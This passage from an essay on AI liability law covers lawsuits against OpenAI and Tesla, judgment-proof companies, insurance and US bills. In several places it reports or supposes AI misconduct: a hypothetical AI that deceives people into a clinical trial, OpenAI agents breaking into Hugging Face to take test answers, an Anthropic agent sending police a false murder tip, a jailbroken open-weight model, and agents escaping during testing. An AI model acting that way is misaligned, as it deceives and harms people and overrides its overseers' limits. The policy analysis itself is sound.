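Florida is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features to release. If so, he could affect the risk, which is the first condition for blame to prevent harm. The state also recounts disputes from his earlier time at the start-up Loopt and the investment firm Y Combinator, which may bear on his honesty but are little evidence of how much control he has over ChatGPT.

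Executives may take risks that are bad for the company if they expect to leave before anyone sues. Leaving won't protect them if courts hold them personally liable. Character.AI's founders returned to Google in 2024, as part of a deal worth $2.7 billion to their old company, and Garcia sued weeks later (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Her suit named both men, and Kentucky has since sued them too. In Garcia's case, they disputed the Florida court's jurisdiction over them, but the case settled before the judge ruled on that.

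The threat is weaker if the company reimburses its executives or buys insurance for them, as companies commonly do, but it can less easily protect them from prison. Florida's prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading conversations between ChatGPT and a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office).

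Personal liability can also make executives too cautious. Suppose a new feature would earn a company $5 million and cause $1 million of expected harm. An executive who receives 1% of the profit would gain $50,000 from releasing it. If they faced $100,000 in expected personal damages, they would cancel the feature, and society would lose $4 million. If they instead faced 1% of the expected harm, or $10,000, they would release it. The penalty works best when it is in proportion to what the executive gains from taking the risk.

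No court has yet ruled on Florida's claims against Altman, and there is no sign that naming him as a defendant changed ChatGPT. Any effect it had would be hard to separate from the effect of suing OpenAI.

### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

Unlike the chatbot cases, one lawsuit over Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, has produced a large jury award. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

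In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault for a fatal Model S crash and put the rest of the fault on the driver, McGee, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla's share of the victims' losses was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

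The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal was still pending in July. That month, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to cancel the award or limit the punitive part to three times the ordinary damages. They argued that excessive punishment discourages useful innovation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI five weeks earlier.

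The limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million and Tesla's total to $172 million. Shavell's rule sets damages by dividing the loss by the chance of having to pay. If Tesla's proper share of the loss is $43 million, the rule gives a total of $243 million if Tesla pays for about 18% of such crashes and $172 million if it pays for 25%. Nobody outside the company can calculate the real percentage, partly because Tesla settles many cases confidentially.

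### What Tesla changed

| Date | Change | Kind of change | Recent pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Tesla updates the software in two million cars, adding stronger alerts and suspending Autopilot's steering for drivers who repeatedly ignore them | System and warning | A federal safety investigation that began in 2021 |
| Spring 2024 | Tesla adds "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving | Warning | A California case over misleading names that began in 2022 |
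| January 2026 | Tesla stops including Autopilot's steering feature in new cars in the US and Canada | Access | The Benavides verdict and a ruling in the California case |
| February 2026 | Tesla stops using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing | Warning | California's threat to suspend Tesla's sales licence |

The verdict can't have caused the first two changes, which came before it, but the pending lawsuit might have contributed. The largest change to how the system behaved followed an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car-safety regulator.

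The verdict is also unlikely to have been the main cause of the February change. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had ruled that the name was misleading and given Tesla a deadline to fix it. Tesla dropped the name from its marketing in California, which suggests it was responding to the department, since a Florida jury's verdict would have given it no particular reason to start there.

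The January change is harder to explain. It came five months after the verdict and one month after the California ruling, but it also gave buyers a reason to subscribe to Full Self-Driving, which provides more automation. Cars that Tesla had already sold kept the feature.

None of these changes limits the system to the roads it was designed for. Such a limit might have prevented McGee's 2019 crash, and the NTSB had recommended it to Tesla and other manufacturers in 2017. That year, General Motors launched a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. The company adopted these stronger precautions without a verdict like this one.

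Since the verdict, Tesla has settled more cases, including one over a pedestrian killed by a car using Full Self-Driving. In September 2026 it settled another over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in 2023, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the judge in that case had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. The same article puts the total claimed from Tesla in such cases at $14.5 billion.

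Buyers have also sued over Tesla's promises about self-driving. Tesla has asked an appeals court to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that they can't prove every buyer saw the statement they are suing over (Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*). These suits could make Tesla's marketing more accurate, but claims over wasted purchases give Tesla less reason to prevent crashes than claims by crash victims do.

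A company can also respond to blame by trying to weaken the law. A firm that lobbies for Tesla in Florida has recently begun lobbying on liability for driver-assistance systems. A state senator introduced a bill to limit manufacturers' liability for these systems, but the bill stalled in March 2026. Such a law would reduce what Tesla expects to pay for future crashes without making any car safer.

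Nobody has reliably measured whether Tesla's changes reduced harm. In April 2024 the federal regulator opened a review of the December 2023 update, after at least 20 crashes in cars that had received it. Without knowing how far those cars had driven, it's impossible to tell whether crashes became rarer. Tesla publishes the average distance its cars travel between crashes, but these figures can't isolate the effect of a change because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are less frequent anyway.

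### Learning after a harm and deterrence before one

Garcia's son and Benavides Leon died before the companies made any of these changes. Any threat of blame at the time was too weak or too distant to prevent their deaths. The later changes can protect other people, but they aren't evidence that the original threat worked.

The companies may have learned that their products were more dangerous than they had thought, or that they were more likely to have to pay for harms. In the earlier example, a strictly liable company buys the $40,000 fix only if it thinks its chance of paying for a harm is at least 40%. If a lawsuit against another company raises its estimate from 2% to 50%, it buys the fix, even though it has learned nothing new about the danger.

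In 2024, chatbot makers had good reason to think they were unlikely to pay damages, since no court had yet treated a chatbot as a product. The May 2025 ruling in Garcia's case should have made paying seem more likely. Yet none of the chatbot changes in the table came in the three months after the ruling, while several came soon after news of a death or a new lawsuit. This suggests that publicity mattered more than the ruling, but the evidence is weak because changes begun in May could have taken months to finish.

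A better test would compare chatbots launched after May 2025 by companies that nobody had sued with similar chatbots launched earlier. If only the later ones had age checks and crisis safeguards at launch, the threat of blame may have prevented harm. California's law now requires some of these safeguards, so researchers would learn most from the ones it doesn't require.

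## What if the harm is larger than the company can pay?

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company threatened with damages can lose only what it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it might owe. Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose the company in the earlier example has only $3 million. The $40,000 fix halves a 2% yearly chance of a $10 million harm, so it prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year. But an accident would cost this company $3 million at most, so the fix saves it only $30,000 a year. The company declines the fix because it costs more than that.

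Higher damages don't help, because the company could still pay only $3 million if a court awarded $100 million. The company also has no financial reason to make a large accident smaller. A $1,000 measure that cut the harm from $10 million to $5 million would save other people an average of $100,000 a year, but the company would still lose the same $3 million in an accident.

A judgment-proof company may also sell a product that does more harm than good. If the product earns $90,000 a year before accident costs and its expected harm is $200,000 a year, society loses $110,000 a year on average. The company keeps selling it because its own expected loss is only $60,000 a year.

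Negligence works better than strict liability when the harm is larger than the company can pay. Under negligence, a company that buys the fix avoids liability altogether, so buying it saves more money than it would under strict liability, where the company would still be liable for any harm that occurs.

| Company's assets | Saving from the fix under strict liability | Saving from the fix under negligence |
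|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 (buys) | $200,000 (buys) |
| $3 million | $30,000 (doesn't buy) | $60,000 (buys) |
| $1 million | $10,000 (doesn't buy) | $20,000 (doesn't buy) |

The company needs $4 million in assets before it buys the fix under strict liability, but only $2 million under negligence. This counts against strict liability for small AI companies, as long as courts know that the fix exists and treat it as reasonable care. Courts often won't do so for the most capable models.

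### Pollution, hazardous work and oil wells

Three studies of other industries suggest that companies respond to limits on what they can lose. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) examined a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The decision changed the law more in some parts of the United States than in others, which allowed a difference-in-differences comparison. Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%. The subsidiaries seem to have invested less in pollution control, since increased production didn't explain the rise.

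This is good evidence because the companies didn't choose the change in the law. It also shows that a rich company can be judgment-proof in practice if it keeps its risky work in a poor subsidiary.

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examined whether dangerous work moves to small firms. Diseases such as cancer can take decades to appear, and by then a small firm may have closed. The study compared industries that exposed workers to different levels of hazard, and estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. This evidence is less direct than Akey and Appel's, because small firms could have entered these industries for other reasons, and the study counted firms, not injuries.

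One remedy is to require a form of insurance, as Texas began to do for all oil and gas producers in the early 2000s. Before then, producers could pollute groundwater or abandon wells and then go bankrupt instead of paying for the damage. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied the effects of the change. An earlier draft reported that about 6% of producers left the market immediately, most of them small firms with worse environmental records than average. Small producers that stayed cut their output slightly, and environmental damage fell sharply. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production.

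The Texas result is encouraging for AI, but an insurer can look up how many wells a producer has abandoned, and a new AI company has no comparable record to check.

### Small deployers and open-weight models

The 1,000 small companies running chatbots on one developer's model could each pay for a wrong refund, but few could pay if their bot leaked every customer's bank details. If the developer was also responsible for the leak, joint and several liability would let those customers collect from it instead.

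Open-weight models make this harder. Their developers publish the model, so anyone can download it, change it and run it without supervision. A person who removes the safeguards and attacks a hospital may have no money, and the victim may never find out who it was. That can leave the developer as the only known party with assets. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks a court could plausibly hold the developer liable even for a somewhat modified model. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts typically refuse to impose strict liability on the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's control.

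Some of these developers are also abroad. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to give dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. An American victim of an attack that used such information might win a lawsuit against a foreign developer but collect nothing because the developer has few assets in the United States. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but countries competing over AI may be slow to sign them.

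A developer that can afford to pay might stop releasing open models under strict liability. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists this as a possible drawback of the rule, along with developers moving into their customers' businesses. Such a move would make sense for a developer that had to pay for its customers' mistakes anyway, since it could then control how the model was used. This could make AI safer but leave fewer companies competing.

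### Catastrophes

Every company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, if the disaster is large enough. Suppose an AI system kills a million people. If we value each life at $10 million, the harm is $10 trillion, and a developer worth $500 billion could pay at most 5% of it.

Suppose also that the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and that a safety programme costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance. The programme would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year but would save the developer only $250 million. A developer that cared only about money would not fund it. Its managers presumably care about other things too, including their own survival, but if they are careful for those reasons, liability is not what makes them careful.

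Courts may not demand even the 5%. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability for very large harms because they consider enormous damages unfair or socially undesirable. After a bad enough catastrophe, there might be no working court to hear the case.

In 2024, Anthropic told California lawmakers that it preferred deterrence to enforcement before any harm occurs, with companies held responsible for actual catastrophes. Weil agrees with the emphasis on deterrence but replies that holding companies responsible only after a catastrophe can't deter the worst outcomes, since nobody could sue over human extinction. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive had signed a public statement that treated extinction from AI as a serious risk.

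### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, a court would order the company to pay for that harm, plus punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them fall ill. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone, and the punitive damages would reflect the danger that a more capable system with the same fault might behave well until it had a chance to do something much worse.

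How well the proposal works depends on how many of these warning shots occur for each catastrophe. The table uses invented numbers for a company that can pay at most $1 billion, including insurance. Its product has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. To make the company bear all of that expected harm, a court must set the damages for each warning shot at $100 million divided by the yearly chance of a warning shot.

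| Warning shots per catastrophe | Yearly chance of a warning shot | Punitive damages needed each time | What the company expects to pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 100 | 1% | $10 billion | $10 million |
| 10 | 0.1% | $100 billion | $1 million |

With 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, the company can just afford the damages and its expected liability equals the full expected harm, but with only ten, its liability falls to 1% of that harm. Weil gives the same two ratios and accepts that his scheme would probably fail at ten to one. He thinks governments may then need to approve AI models before release, as they do with medicines.

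Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was arguably a warning shot. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) calls the reported data loss fairly benign, since the agents took answers to a test, but says it is easy to imagine them reaching more sensitive targets. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. A court applying Weil's idea would have to estimate how likely the same failure was to cause a disaster, and experts might disagree by a factor of a thousand.

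American courts also limit punitive damages. In 2003 the Supreme Court said few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the patients in the clinical trial lost $5 million, a $1 billion punitive award would be 200 times their loss, and an appeals court would probably cut it.

Another objection is that companies might prevent the small incidents that serve as warnings without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose that, for the company in the table's first row, a $5 million filter would catch 90% of the small incidents but do nothing about the catastrophe, while $30 million of better training would halve the chance of both.

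| The company buys | Spending | Expected punitive damages | Total | Expected harm from catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| The filter | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million | $100 million |
| The training | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million | $50 million |
| Both | $35 million | $5 million | $40 million | $50 million |

The company buys only the filter. The chance of a catastrophe stays the same, and the public now gets a tenth of the warnings.

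He accepts that this could happen, and proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing more of the small harms would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Here the cheapest way is the filter, which wouldn't reduce that risk, so the court would award little or nothing in punitive damages. The company would then have no reason to buy the filter just to avoid punitive damages, but it would have no reason to pay for the training either. This approach stops the rule from rewarding concealment, but gives up deterrence when concealment is cheap. Judges would also have to compare safety measures that AI researchers themselves struggle to evaluate.

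Rather than hide warnings, a company could simply not look for them. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill out US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn reports that Anthropic seems to have found these incidents months after they happened, while reviewing its agents' logs. A company that expected a huge punitive award might not review its logs. The White House responded to the disclosure by ordering developers to disclose every such incident they knew of, but the order doesn't require them to search for others.

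These two incidents would also have fallen outside Weil's scheme. The police treated the tip as spam and nobody processed the applications, so no one was injured and no one could have sued. A regulator can investigate near misses, so it can learn about catastrophic risk from many more incidents than a court can.

### When insurance makes companies more careful

The Texas oil rule made companies responsible for harms they couldn't have paid for themselves. If the law required the $3 million company to carry $10 million of insurance, an insurer that could see whether the company had the fix would cut the premium by $100,000 if it did, so the company would buy the fix. If the product earned only $90,000 a year, the company would stop selling it, which is also the right result.

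The company wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily. It expects to lose $60,000 a year without insurance, while full insurance would cost it $100,000 even with the fix, mostly to protect victims it would otherwise leave unpaid.

Insurance can make a richer company less careful, because an insured company gains nothing from a fix its insurer can't see. Economists call this loss of incentive moral hazard. Insurance prevents harm overall only when everything insurers do to reduce losses outweighs the moral hazard, a comparison Trout (2025) makes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

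Insurers can leave the customer with part of the loss, charge riskier customers more, inspect them, or refuse to cover companies that ignore a safety standard. Some have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. But insurers have also set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. An insurer that relies on box-ticking would reward companies for defensive documentation, just as a court that trusts paperwork would.

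Trout expects insurance to help most with rare, severe accidents that hurt people who aren't the company's customers. These bystanders can't take their business elsewhere, and people tend to neglect disasters they have never seen. Trout thinks young AI companies with confident founders are especially likely to neglect such disasters, and that competition for market share makes the neglect worse.

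AI developers are unlikely to get this kind of insurance without government action, because ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophes. Some insurers also exclude AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from policies. Standard policy wording that took effect in January 2026 lets insurers exclude harm from generative AI. Specialist insurers have begun to cover mistakes by chatbots and agents, but only for limited amounts. The Financial Times also reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million, which is 0.003% of the $10 trillion disaster above. One of the newspaper's sources disputed the $300 million figure.

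When an insurer excludes AI harms, a large company bears its own losses again and so has more reason to prevent them. A small company can't cover those losses, so the exclusion just leaves victims unpaid.

Trout recommends requiring the largest developers to insure against catastrophes through a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. The law would bar "pure captives", insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because the risk would stay with the company. Dattani also proposes a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). It would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. Each developer would help pay for its rivals' accidents, so it would have a reason to care about their safety. Trout works for an insurer of AI companies that Dattani helped to found,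 so both could gain from such rules, although the insurer didn't fund Trout's research.

A mutual insurer would help pay for harms that are too large for one developer to cover but not for all of them together. It couldn't cover a $10 trillion harm. Its inspectors might still prevent a disaster of that size by finding the danger first, but a regulator could carry out the same inspections without providing insurance. Premiums would also be hard to set, since someone has to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened.

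### Critics of liability

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, opposes open-ended injury lawsuits against AI companies. He argues that innovation tends to flourish where liability is limited, and gives Covid vaccines, rocket launches and software as examples. He would rather have companies and their customers agree by contract who pays for foreseeable harms, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms. Developers who took part would get protection from injury lawsuits in return.

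A contract between a developer and a customer can set a price for the customer's risk, but bystanders haven't signed it. Ball would let contracts include compensation for bystanders, and lawmakers could require it. Without that requirement, the developer and the customer would both gain by leaving bystanders out.

Ball is closer to his opponents on catastrophes. He says his contracts wouldn't cover them and doubts that liability does much to prevent them either. He suggests technical standards aimed narrowly at catastrophic risk or, once people understand the risk better, collective insurance like the nuclear industry's. Weil objects to copying the nuclear scheme because it caps what a plant owner can owe. A cap may be reasonable if the aim is to compensate victims, but it recreates the judgment-proof problem by law.

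Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, supported a ten-year federal ban on many state AI laws in 2025. He feared that fifty sets of liability rules would hold back innovation and hurt small developers most. The Senate removed the ban from its bill, but the argument has continued. Weil replies that under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes and doesn't have to follow different safety procedures in each state.

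That answers the worry about paperwork better than the worry about small developers. In theory, a company with few assets has an advantage under strict liability, since it can't lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance removes this advantage, and some small companies would close, as they did in Texas. Whether that is good or bad depends on how dangerous their products are. Requiring the same cover for a recipe bot as for a model that can hack a bank would close many harmless businesses.

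Other critics worry about competition with China. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, several Republicans argued that the United States must not fall behind in AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Liability can slow a developer down, but an American court can also hold a Chinese developer liable for harm in the United States, although collecting the money is harder.

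### Proposals in Washington

President Trump has mostly preferred voluntary commitments, such as the safety accord that AI executives signed in September 2026, which he called "morally binding". By October his administration had also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Embracing liability doesn't settle which companies would pay.

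Several bills would make it easier to sue over AI harms. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to bring product liability claims (Senate Judiciary Committee, *One Pager AI LEAD Act*). In the House, Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Both could raise the chance that a company has to pay for a harm it can afford, but making it easier to sue doesn't increase the amount a company is able to pay.

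Some people want to go further and make developers strictly liable. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged this at the September hearing. Porcaro argues that the law already has a suitable category, "ultrahazardous" activities, because no amount of care can remove all the risk that advanced AI poses to computer networks. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. A rule based on what a model can do would exempt ordinary chatbots, but it would cover small developers with dangerous models as well as OpenAI, and the small developers are more likely to be unable to pay damages.

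Criminal law can punish people who have no money to lose. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would amend the main federal law against hacking. By one account, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. An operator would be liable if it knew the agent would recklessly cause damage. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

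Prison would matter as much to the managers of a $3 million company as to those of a $500 billion one. The bill's test for developers resembles negligence, so it also avoids some of strict liability's weakness with companies that can't pay. The bill would also address a problem Ohm described at the hearing: hacking laws often require proof of intent, and an agent may break into a computer without any human intending it. But executives who face prison for failing to take "reasonable" precautions, when the field hasn't settled what those are, may turn to producing paperwork to protect themselves or withdraw useful products.

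The government could also act before any harm occurs, regardless of whether the company could pay for it. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most capable models to design them to prevent catastrophes. The bill would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

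A power to block releases works only if the government can tell which models are dangerous, and in September the senators were still arguing over who should run the tests. It also wouldn't stop an agent from escaping while its developer tests it before release. The draft would also override state AI laws. If the final version blocked injury lawsuits under state law too, developers would no longer face the threat of damages for the smaller harms, which they can afford to pay for.
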